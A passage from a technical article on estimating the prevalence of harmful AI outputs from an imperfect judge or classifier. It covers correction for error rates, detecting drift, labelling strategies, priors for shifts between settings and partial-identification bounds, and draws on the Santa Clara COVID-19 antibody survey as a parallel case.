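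Sensitivity also rose, from 0.40 to 0.79, because harmful prompts scored higher too. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the updated system flags 15.8% of all prompts, and correcting that flag rate with the old error rates gives a harm rate of 38%. The range test would miss this error because 15.8% lies between the validated false-positive rate of 1% and the validated sensitivity of 40%. In the one test where the false-positive rate fell by more than half, sensitivity dropped from 0.74 to 0.37. At the same 1% harm rate, the flag rate would be about 0.4%, which the range test would catch because it is well below the validated false-positive rate of 1%.

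Shire and Kim compared several ways of detecting such changes without new labels. Their own check runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and computes the mean and standard deviation of the new scores. It then estimates the share of scores above the threshold, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, and raises an alarm if that share has at least doubled or halved. They tested the checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. In about 103 of these, the false-positive rate on separate harmless prompts had doubled or halved.

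| Check | What raises an alarm | Changed combinations that it flagged | Other combinations that it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | The rate at least doubles or at least halves | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Ranking | Area under the curve falls by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | The distribution of scores on harmless prompts changes | 96.6% | 54.3% |

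The ranking check missed nearly everything because the ranking had hardly changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, so it also reacts to changes that barely affect the share above the threshold, and it raised false alarms on almost half of the combinations where little had changed. Counting the stored prompts that passed the threshold worked about as well as the bell-curve estimate, flagging 93.6% of the changed combinations and clearing 88.6% of the rest. Shire and Kim give no intervals for these percentages, and the 156 combinations are far from independent because they come from only nine pairings of update and dataset. For an update of Qwen 2.5, the bell-curve check caught about one in three of the changed combinations.

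Harmless prompts can't be used to estimate sensitivity. In the Mistral example, using the new false-positive rate with the old sensitivity would give an estimated harm rate of 2.6%, which is far better than 38% but still well above the true 1%.

A developer whose judge reads text has to adapt the method, because rerunning the judge on stored outputs would give much the same verdicts as before. Staff can instead store harmless prompts, have the new model answer them, run the judge on the answers, and read the ones it flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, 20,000 answers would produce about 40 flags to read. The stored prompts must resemble current traffic, though. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting a threshold on harmless prompts from a different population failed to restore the intended false-positive rate.

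### Testing the old calibration with new labels

*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a test that uses a few new labels for each new model, time period or group of users. The developer first learns to predict the correct label from the judge's score, using labelled answers from the old model. Staff then label a random sample of the new model's answers and subtract the prediction from each label. The average of these differences estimates the bias of the old calibration on the new model, because

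$$\text{true mean} - \text{predicted mean} = \text{mean of (label} - \text{prediction)}$$

for any way of making the predictions. If the average is clearly different from zero, the paper advises developers either to recalibrate on the new model or to stop reporting absolute values for it.

The paper tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with Llama 3.3 70B as the old model and GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The calibration passed for a rerun of the same model, for the same model with a different system prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version told to give poor and confusing answers, where it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. The labels treated as correct on Chatbot Arena came from GPT-5, so those results test whether GPT-4.1 nano keeps agreeing with GPT-5,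 which might make the same mistakes.

The paper recommends about 50 to 200 labels per model, which can be enough for average quality but not for rare harm. In the second scenario, 200 random conversations would include 0.4 harmful ones on average, and the bias of 0.49 percentage points would be smaller than the test's standard error of about 0.6 points. The developer would need roughly 2,500 labels to detect that bias four times out of five. The average error can also be zero when errors in different groups cancel out, so the paper suggests checking bands of the judge's score separately if those bands matter.

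*Causal Judge Evaluation* also tested the claim by Lee and colleagues that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased under distribution shift. It varied the share of positive labels in the calibration set from 30% to 70%, while the share in the test data stayed at about 51%. The average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.007. The paper's own method, which assumes that each score keeps the same meaning, was off by 0.14 at both 30% and 70%. When the shares matched, that method's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. But like the simulation by Lee and colleagues, this test varied only the class balance, so it supports the claim only for label shift.

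### Correcting within observable groups

If the developer can see part of the change in case mix, it can correct for that part with the method that Lee and colleagues suggested, a separate correction for each observable group. For groups *g*, such as topics, with shares *π* of the traffic, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_g \pi_g\, \frac{f_g - a_g}{J_g}$$

where *a* is the judge's false-positive rate on the group's validation cases.

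Suppose that in the first scenario all 2,000 harmful conversations are on sensitive topics and a classifier sorts the traffic by topic without error. The judge flags 0.1% of ordinary chat, which equals its false-positive rate there, so the estimated harm in that group is zero. Sensitive topics make up 2.2% of the traffic, and the judge flags 10.9% of them. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 5% and dividing by a J of 0.859 gives a harm rate of 6.8% in the group, or 0.15% of all traffic. The single correction had given −2.5%. In the second scenario the method can't work at first, because the validation set contains no harmless cases on sensitive topics. But sorting the traffic would show the developer that a tenth of it is on topics for which the validation set has no harmless cases, and staff could then label some.

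The estimate of 0.15% is still below the true 0.2% because the harmful conversations have become subtler, which lowers the judge's sensitivity, and grouping by topic doesn't correct for that. Grouping by severity would require staff to label the traffic first. Using the judge's own score to estimate severity doesn't help, because every conversation in a group may then get the same verdict, which makes J zero and the formula unusable. A second model could sort the conversations by severity, but it would probably put much of the subtle harm among the harmless conversations too.

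Some visible features correlate with severity. For instance, a program can find replies that open with a refusal, although most of them will be harmless. If this search found all of the partial or hedged harm in the example, and the developer had the right false-positive rate for each group, the estimate would rise from 0.15% to 0.17%. The rest of the gap comes from the subtle harm, which would still be grouped with the overt harm.

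Small groups make the estimate noisy. If a topic has 5% of the traffic and 48 harmless validation cases, one more false flag among those cases would lower the overall harm estimate by about 0.1 percentage points, half of the true rate. Even large groups can be too small when harm is this rare. In the first scenario, the judge should wrongly flag about one of the 1,200 harmless validation cases of ordinary chat, and each additional false flag lowers the harm estimate by 0.09 points. Using more groups removes more bias only if the developer has enough labels in each, and a group with very few harmful cases may appear to have a J close to zero.

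### Fresh labels from flagged and unflagged traffic

Staff can avoid the transport assumption by labelling the traffic whose harm rate they want, and the judge's verdicts can make this labelling more efficient. Staff draw one random sample from the flagged conversations and another from the rest, then weight each result by its share of the traffic:

$$\hat{h} = f \times p_{\text{flagged}} + (1-f) \times p_{\text{passed}}$$

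Here *p* is the share of each labelled sample that is harmful. *Causal Judge Evaluation* gives the general rule of weighting each label by one divided by the chance that staff would select that item. The correction for verification bias uses the same weights. The estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, if staff choose items at random within each group and record the labelling rates.

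In the second scenario, the judge flags 7,276 of the million conversations, of which 1,388 are harmful. It passes the other 992,724, of which 612, or about one in 1,600, are harmful. The table compares five ways to use 3,000 fresh labels. The first four figures come from Chen and colleagues' variance formulas, for labels drawn at random from all the traffic.

| Use of the 3,000 fresh labels | Standard error, in percentage points (true rate 0.20%) |
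|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with both error rates estimated from the labels | 0.21 |
| Simplest prediction-powered inference | 0.15 |
| Counting the harmful ones and ignoring the judge | 0.08 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | 0.08 |
| 300 labels on flagged and 2,700 on passed conversations | 0.05 |

Chen and colleagues prove that when the yes-or-no labels come from a random sample of all traffic, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is asymptotically as precise as any estimator can be without further assumptions. Rogan–Gladen and the simplest prediction-powered inference are both less precise here than an estimate from the staff labels alone, because false alarms are three times as common as harm and add more noise than the verdicts remove. The judge helps most when staff use its verdicts to choose which conversations to label. The best split puts 90% of the labels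 on passed conversations, where most of the uncertainty is, although reviewers usually prefer to read flagged ones.

These standard errors are approximate because the 2,700 passed conversations would include only 1.7 harmful ones on average. About one time in five they would include none, in which case the estimate would be 0.14% and the usual formula would give an interval that is much too narrow.

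The same shortage of harmful conversations makes sensitivity hard to measure precisely. The true sensitivity is 0.694, but staff would estimate 0.79 if they found one harmful conversation among the 2,700 passed ones, and 0.49 if they found four. They would have to label about 49,000 passed conversations to find 30 harmful ones.

Staff can reduce the amount of labelling by concentrating on the passed conversations most likely to be harmful. If all the harm is on sensitive topics, about one in 160 of the passed conversations on those topics is harmful, and 2,700 labels would find about 17. But the developer has to check that ordinary chat contains no harm. If staff also labelled 700 passed conversations of ordinary chat and one was harmful, it would represent about 1,300 others and raise the estimate by 0.13 percentage points. If none was harmful, ordinary chat could still contain more harm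 than all the sensitive topics combined.

### Correcting the judge or estimating harm directly

Fresh labels on both flagged and unflagged conversations give a harm rate for only one period and one model. A developer can also use fewer labels and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. Labels on flagged conversations are enough to measure the false-positive rate, because all false positives are flagged and nearly all traffic is harmless. In the second scenario, the judge flags 0.73% of conversations and about 81% of those flags are false, so the false-positive rate is about 0.81 × 0.73%, or 0.59%. The developer can use this false-positive rate in the formula with the old sensitivity of 0.909.

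| Method in the second scenario | Fresh labels | Average estimate | Standard error | What must carry over from validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates | 0 | 0.69% | 0.07 points | Sensitivity and specificity |
| New false-positive rate, old sensitivity | 300 | 0.15% | 0.02 points | Sensitivity |
| Direct estimate from flagged and passed conversations | 3,000 | 0.20% | 0.05 points | Nothing |

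The 300 labels remove most of the error because specificity matters most when harm is rare. For a new model, they can also be used to check directly whether the false-positive rate has changed, which may not be apparent from ΔJ.

The combined estimate is too low, and its small standard error does not reflect that. But as long as the judge's sensitivity in deployment stays the same, the estimate is too low by the same proportion every month, so it can still show whether harm is rising. To correct the estimate, staff could label 2,700 passed conversations each month and pool the results. After a year they would have found about 20 missed harmful conversations, enough to place the sensitivity between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. This would be a yearly average, so it would hide any monthly changes in sensitivity.

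## Widening priors and bounds for an unseen setting

Before a launch there is no deployment traffic to label, and afterwards a customer may refuse to share its conversations. In either case the developer has only the validation counts and, at best, a flag rate. It can still apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, but the interval around the result has to allow for the judge behaving differently in the new setting.

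Suppose a judge passes 995 of 1,000 harmless validation items, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The usual 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. A Bayesian interval that starts with every rate equally likely is nearly the same, 0.22% to 1.16%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) constructs an interval for prevalence that allows for sampling error in the share of positive tests, the sensitivity and the specificity. But these intervals only describe how much the figures would vary across new samples from the same source. With 10,000 harmless items and the same pass rate, the first interval would shrink to between 0.38% and 0.66%, but the rate on a new product's traffic could still easily be 0.2% or 2%.

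### Adding a shift between settings

The wider interval needs a second source of variation, and it is easiest to add on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). For a specificity of 0.995 it is ln(199), or 5.29. On this scale a shift can never push a specificity above 1, and a given shift multiplies the odds of a false alarm by the same factor whatever the starting rate. Let *c* be the specificity in validation and *c′* the specificity in deployment, as before. Then

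$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

The standard deviation τ measures how far specificity typically moves from one setting to another. With τ = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds of a false alarm by 1.65, and 95% of shifts stay within a factor of 2.7. With τ = 1, 95% of shifts stay within a factor of 7.

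The validated log-odds has a sampling error of its own, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{995} + \frac{1}{5}} = 0.45$$

The squares of independent errors add, so a sampling error of 0.45 and τ = 0.5 give a total error of √(0.45² + 0.5²) = 0.67. Ten times as many labels would cut the sampling error to 0.14 but the total only to 0.52.

The next table converts these totals to false-positive rates and then to harm rates, assuming that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and flags 2% of a million conversations. With that many conversations, the flag rate has almost no sampling error. The corrected harm rate is 1.7% in every row.

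| Harmless validation items | τ | Standard deviation, log-odds | False-positive rate, 95% interval | Harm rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.21% to 1.20% | 0.9% to 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.38% to 0.66% | 1.5% to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.13% to 1.84% | 0.2% to 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.18% to 1.37% | 0.7% to 2.0% |

A developer who ignored the shift and bought 9,000 more labels would report a harm rate of 1.5% to 1.8%. Allowing for the shift widens that range to 0.7% to 2.0%. The sampling part of the uncertainty is about one divided by the square root of the number of false alarms found, so four false alarms are enough to bring it down to a τ of 0.5. After a few dozen false alarms, more labels from the same source hardly change the interval.

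The interval for sensitivity should be widened in the same way. If the judge caught 270 of 300 harmful items and τ is again 0.5, its sensitivity in the new setting lies between about 0.76 and 0.96. Including this uncertainty raises the top of the harm interval in the third row only from 2.1% to about 2.2%, because harm is rare.

### Learning the spread from several settings

A developer can estimate the spread between settings if it has validated the same judge in several of them. Suppose it has used a judge in four products and labelled 2,000 harmless outputs from each. The judge wrongly flagged 4, 10, 14 and 30 of them, or 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.7% and 1.5%. The log-odds of these four rates have a variance of 0.71. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.11, the average of the four sampling variances. The remaining 0.59 is the estimated variance between products, which gives a standard deviation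 σ of about 0.77.

For a fifth product, the developer needs a prediction. With *K* validated settings and an average sampling variance *v*, the variance of the prediction is approximately

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{v}{K}$$

The σ² outside the fraction accounts for the new product's own deviation from the average. The rest is uncertainty about where the average lies, which shrinks as *K* grows. With only one validated setting, the between-setting part is 2σ², because both the old and new settings deviate from the average. A shift from one setting to another therefore has a τ of about 1.4σ.

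In the example, the average product has a false-positive rate of 0.57%, with a 95% interval from 0.15% to 2.1%. The interval for a new product is wider, from 0.04% to 8.6%. The developer is about to deploy in one new product, so the wider interval applies. Reporting the interval for the average instead would make the estimate look far too precise. With data from a hundred products, that interval would shrink almost to a point, but the next product could still differ from the others as much as they differ from each other.

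Both intervals use a multiplier of 3.2 instead of the usual 1.96, because four products give only a rough estimate of σ. With three settings the multiplier is 4.3, and with two it is 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. A developer with two or three settings needs information about the spread from elsewhere.

Fiedler provides some of that information, from measurements of two judges on two models' answers in four subjects. On the log-odds scale, the share of correct answers that a judge accepted typically shifted by about 1.5 between the two models (the root mean square over the eight comparisons). The figure is 0.46 without biology, where both judges did far worse on Gemma 3. The share of wrong answers rejected shifted by 0.38. Sampling noise inflates all three figures. If the wrong answers were the harmful outputs, the first two figures would describe specificity, so including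 or excluding biology would change τ for specificity about threefold.

Moving to another dataset can matter more than changing the model. For the three guards that Islam and colleagues tested on three datasets each, σ for the false-positive rate is between 0.9 and 1.4, though different definitions of harm account for part of this variation. So a τ of 0.5 is a moderate choice for a new model with the same users, but probably too small for a new source of conversations.

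Developers also have to decide which results to combine. *A hierarchical Bayesian model for estimating age-specific COVID-19 infection fatality rates* (2023) pools data across locations that used the same antibody test but not across tests, because different tests detect different antibodies. Pooling results for the same judge but not across judges is similarly sensible, since one judge's average error rates are a poor guide to another's. Developers shouldn't copy the model's assumption that a test has identical error rates at every location, which amounts to setting τ to zero.

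### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much the spread can matter. In April 2020 Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of known cases. That would have meant the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

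Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the 50 positives in stages. They first used the accuracy data from the original report. The test had correctly identified 399 of 401 known negative samples and 103 of 122 known positive ones. They assumed that the test performed identically everywhere, gave the prevalence and both error rates uniform priors, and left out the demographic adjustment. The 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0 to 1.8%, because with two false positives in 401 samples, the true false-positive rate could be high enough to account for all 50 positives.

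Bendavid and colleagues then published a revised report with 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity, and pooled each set as if it were one large study. The test correctly classified 3,308 of 3,324 negative samples and 130 of 157 positive ones. Gelman (2020), in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study*, ran the pooled model on these counts and got an interval of 0.7% to 1.9% for the infection rate, which excludes zero.

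*Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists the counts from each study separately, and they don't look like results from one large study. Seven of the 13 specificity studies found no false positives in 2,412 samples. Four others found 11 in 341, a rate of 3.2%, more than twice the share of Santa Clara residents who tested positive. If conditions in the Santa Clara survey resembled those in these four studies, the survey could have found 50 positives in a county with no infections. In the three sensitivity studies, the test detected 78 of 85 positive samples (92%), 27 of 37 (73%) and 25 of 35 (71%).

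Gelman and Carpenter therefore let each study have its own specificity and sensitivity, drawn from bell curves on the log-odds scale, and treated the Santa Clara survey as one more draw. The spreads of the two curves needed priors of their own. They first used a half-normal prior, the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1, then reduced the scale to 0.3. If a typical sensitivity is 0.8, a spread of 1 would put about two thirds of sensitivities between 0.60 and 0.92, while a spread of 0.3 would put about two thirds between 0.75 and 0.84.

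| Model | Accuracy data | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rates everywhere | First report | 0 to 1.8% |
| Same error rates everywhere | Revised report | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Error rates vary, weak prior on the spread | Revised report | 0 to 16% |
| Error rates vary, stronger prior on the spread | Revised report | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The second row gives the usual central interval, and the other rows give the shortest intervals that hold 95% of the probability. The choice of interval changes the lower end slightly.

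The upper limit of 16% is far above the 1.5% of people who tested positive because the test's sensitivity at a new site is so uncertain. Three studies are too few to rule out a very large spread between sites, and with a large spread the sensitivity at a new site could be as low as 0.065. If the test found only one infection in ten, 1.5% testing positive would mean 15% were infected. The existing studies measured sensitivity fairly well at their own sites but gave little information about the next one. In Gelman's version of this model, the sensitivity in the largest of the three studies lay between 0.82 and 0.96, while the prediction for Santa Clara lay between 0.06 and 0.98.

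Gelman and Carpenter did not believe that the test missed most infections, so they built that belief into the stronger prior. When they changed the prior's scales, the middle estimate of prevalence hardly moved, but the upper limit depended heavily on the scale for sensitivity, which had to be 0.5 or less to exclude very high prevalences.

The stronger prior is less convincing for specificity. With the weak prior, the estimated spread across the 13 studies was about 1.6. With a scale of 0.3 it fell to 0.7, so the prior pulled the estimate well below what the studies suggested. Gelman and Carpenter note that 13 studies are enough to support a weak prior for specificity. Gelman's earlier analysis tightened only the prior for sensitivity, to a scale of 0.2, and gave an interval of 0.3% to 2.4%. The conclusion holds either way, since both intervals start near zero. The survey was compatible with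 almost no infections, and Gelman and Carpenter add that it was also compatible with the original claims.

A developer who follows this method can fit the counts directly, without computing a log-odds for each setting. That matters for good judges, because a setting with no false alarms has an infinite log-odds. Seven of the 13 specificity studies had no false alarms.

The largest assumption, which Gelman and Carpenter state, is that the earlier studies are relevant to the new one. A judge's accuracy on four ordinary products may predict its accuracy on a fifth, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on traffic from users who are attacking the model. A larger τ is at best a crude allowance for that difference, and the variation among ordinary settings can't show how large τ should be.

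### Shifts with a known direction

The prior for the shift can be centred on a value other than zero. If staff dropped every item on which labellers disagreed, the developer knows that the measured sensitivity and specificity are both too high. Suppose it expects the false-positive rate to be about double the measured 0.5%. It would then centre the shift in specificity on −0.69 (ln 2 is 0.69) and keep τ = 0.5 for the uncertainty around that guess. At a flag rate of 2%, the harm estimate falls from 1.7% to 1.1%, with an interval from 0 to 1.9%.

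Evidence for the direction of a shift needs to concern the case at hand. For a developer moving from a validation set full of harm to ordinary traffic, centring the shift at zero with a larger τ is safer than adopting the medical rule that Usher-Smith and colleagues give for tests moved to a lower-prevalence population. In the comparison of 6,909 medical studies, average specificity differed by about 0.75 on the log-odds scale between the highest and lowest quarters of prevalence, but nobody has shown that AI judges follow the medical pattern. A wrong centre moves the whole interval away from the truth, while a τ that is somewhat too large only widens it.

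Sensitivity and specificity can also shift together. Gelman and Carpenter note that the two are usually negatively correlated in diagnostic tests, since a more cautious threshold improves one and worsens the other, but that differences in the general quality of testing raise or lower both. They suggest placing priors on the threshold and on overall accuracy instead of on the two rates. They could not detect any correlation in their own data, because separate studies had measured the two rates.

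Priors for judges should allow for correlated shifts in the two error rates. The story style that Eiras and colleagues tested made three of four judges more lenient. A more lenient judge misses more harmful outputs and wrongly flags fewer harmless ones, and both changes lower the corrected harm rate. Under a prior with independent shifts, this combination is unlikely, so the upper end of the interval is too low.

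### Discounting the validation counts

Some developers may find it easier to discount the validation data than to model a shift. They multiply the validation counts by a factor between 0 and 1 before computing the interval, which Bayesian statisticians call a power prior. In the first example, a factor of 0.45 turns 1,000 items with five false alarms into 450 with about two, which has about the same effect as τ = 0.5.

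A fixed factor discounts the validation data too little as the validation set grows. With 10,000 items and a factor of 0.45, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale falls to 0.21, whereas a τ of 0.5 would keep it at 0.52. The developer would need a factor of about 0.07 to match. Capping how much the validation labels count works better. For a given τ, they can never count for more than 1/τ² false alarms, which is four when τ = 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, four false alarms correspond to 800 harmless items, so a validation set of any size should count as fewer than 800.

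People who don't use log-odds can understand discounting, and they can argue about whether 10,000 labels from last year's model should count as 800 from this year's. But discounting doesn't move the centre of the estimate, so it can't express a shift whose direction is known.

### Bounds when no prior is defensible

If the developer has no basis for choosing τ, or its critics won't accept the choice, it can give a range for each error rate and calculate every harm rate that the ranges allow, without saying which values inside them are likely. Economists call this partial identification. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used it early in the pandemic to bound infection rates when most people had not been tested and the tests' accuracy was uncertain. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, modified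 their method to start from a range for the test's sensitivity.

For a judge, write *a* for the false-positive rate and *s* for sensitivity. As long as the flag rate is below the sensitivity, the corrected harm rate falls when either *a* or *s* rises, so the extremes come from opposite corners:

$$h_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{f - a_{\max}}{s_{\max} - a_{\max}}\right), \qquad h_{\max} = \frac{f - a_{\min}}{s_{\min} - a_{\min}}$$

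Take the second scenario of the bias calculation, in which the judge flagged 0.73% of the traffic. Let sensitivity lie between 0.40 and 0.98 and specificity between 0.95 and 0.999, so that the false-positive rate is between 0.1% and 5%. A false-positive rate of 0.73% is inside that range and would account for every flag, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is

$$\frac{0.0073 - 0.001}{0.40 - 0.001} = 0.016$$

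or 1.6%. Unlike the narrow interval around the ordinary correction, these bounds include the true rate of 0.2%.

The ranges run from the judge's worst rates in the earlier examples (on subtle harm and sensitive topics) to its best (on overt harm and ordinary chat). If the traffic contains only these kinds of content and the judge is as accurate on each as it was in validation, the bounds hold for any mix of them. If the traffic includes a kind of harm missing from the validation set, sensitivity can fall below 0.40.

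A developer who can't sort cases into kinds can use the lowest and highest rates that the judge has shown across models and datasets. In Fiedler's eight combinations of subject and model, Mistral Large rejected between 28% and 80% of wrong answers and accepted between 65% and 99% of correct ones. The observed extremes are not safe limits, though. If a new setting is a random draw from the same collection as *K* validated ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *K* + 1, so it falls outside the observed range with probability

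$$\frac{2}{K+1}$$

That chance is 22% for eight settings and 50% for three. The developer would need 39 settings to reduce it to 5%, so a developer with fewer should extend the range beyond the observed extremes. Fiedler's eight settings involve only two models, so they are less informative than eight independent draws.

The bounds also need to allow for sampling error. Stoye explains that the two bounds can be treated separately, with a one-sided confidence limit below the lower bound and another above the upper one. In the example, the judge's 40% sensitivity on subtle harm came from 30 cases, so its one-sided 95% lower limit is about 25%. If staff use that limit and also allow for a false-positive rate of almost zero on ordinary chat, the upper bound rises from 1.6% to 2.9%. This is slightly too cautious, since it takes the worst limit for both rates at once. In Stoye's data, the samples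 were so large that sampling error made no visible difference.

The choice of which quantity to bound also matters. Manski and Molinari started from the share of negative results that were correct, which they put between 60% and 90%. Stoye objects that this range restricts the infection rate before any data are seen. It implies that 10% to 40% of people who test negative are infected, so no data can bring the upper bound on infections below 40% or the lower bound to zero, even if every test comes back negative. For Illinois on 16 March 2020, Manski and Molinari's approach allowed an infection rate of up to 46%, while assuming a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95 gave at most 13%. The 60% to 90% range also implied a sensitivity of 20% to 50% in those data, which Stoye considers far below plausible values. A developer who sets a minimum for the share of passed conversations that are harmful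 makes the same mistake, whereas setting ranges for the judge's sensitivity and specificity doesn't restrict the harm rate in advance.

The corner formula allows every combination of the two error rates within their ranges. Some combinations can be excluded when, for example, they are inconsistent with data from a flawed reference test, and *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on prevalence for that case. The paper assumes that the people screened resemble those in the accuracy study, so its bounds account for errors in the reference labels but not for a change of setting.

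### Are such wide intervals any use?

A product with an interval from 0 to 1.6% could be excellent or bad, but wide bounds can still settle a question. Stoye's weakest assumptions put the infection rate in Italy on 24 April 2020 anywhere between 0.3% and 16.9%. Even if the rate was 16.9%, there had been too many deaths for the virus to be as mild as influenza, as some commentators were then suggesting. Similarly, a developer whose safety limit is 5% can use an upper bound of 1.6% or 2.9% to show that it meets the limit, but neither bound is low enough to show this if the limit is 0.5%.

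The upper end is also sturdier than the lower. At a flag rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 0.90, the harm rate can't exceed 2.2% however large the shift in specificity, because that is the rate if every flag is correct. Only the lower end depends on τ:

| τ | 95% interval for the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% to 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% to 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% to 2.1% |
| 1 | 0 to 2.2% |

Assumptions can narrow the bounds. Stoye's upper limit for Italy drops from 16.9% to 5.1% if the odds of having been tested were at least five times as high for infected people as for others. Stoye uses this to show how the result depends on the assumption, and warns that the tighter bounds are less credible.

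The other complaint, that τ is a guess, is often correct, and the guess can matter a lot. When Gelman and Carpenter changed only the priors on the spreads, the upper limit went from 16% to 2.1%. Gelman and Vehtari tested this kind of dependence by slightly strengthening and weakening parts of the weak-prior model. The prevalence estimate responded about eight times as strongly to the prior on the test's average accuracy as to the survey's own 3,330 results.

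Gelman and Carpenter answer that leaving out τ doesn't avoid the guess. Pooling the data, as Bendavid and colleagues did, in effect assumes τ = 0, which the 13 specificity studies contradict. The statistician William Fithian reached the same conclusion without priors, so the problem doesn't come from Bayesian methods. He found that the specificity data did not fit a single constant rate, and that he could not rule out zero infections in the survey once he allowed the rate to vary. This is a reason to reject τ = 0, but it doesn't justify any particular positive value, and a developer who picks τ after seeing the flag rate could pick whichever value gives the answer they want. The developer should therefore fix τ beforehand and show results for several values, as the table does. Stoye suggests a formal version, in which the analyst uses a set of priors and reports the range of results.

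A developer can also report how large a shift would change the conclusion. With a validated false-positive rate of 0.5% and a flag rate of 2%, the harm rate is zero only if the false-positive rate has quadrupled. The chance of a rate that high is about 2% under the prior with τ = 0.5 and about 10% with τ = 1. Someone who distrusts both values of τ can still judge whether a fourfold increase is believable for the product.

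If the interval covers every value that matters, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for an estimator with a more favourable result. The bounds still show where a small amount of new data would help most. In the second scenario, the lower bound was zero because the false-positive rate was so poorly known. If the developer gained access to the traffic, labelling 300 flagged conversations would narrow the bounds from 0–1.6% to 0.11–0.43%, assuming the same range for sensitivity and allowing for sampling error in the labels.
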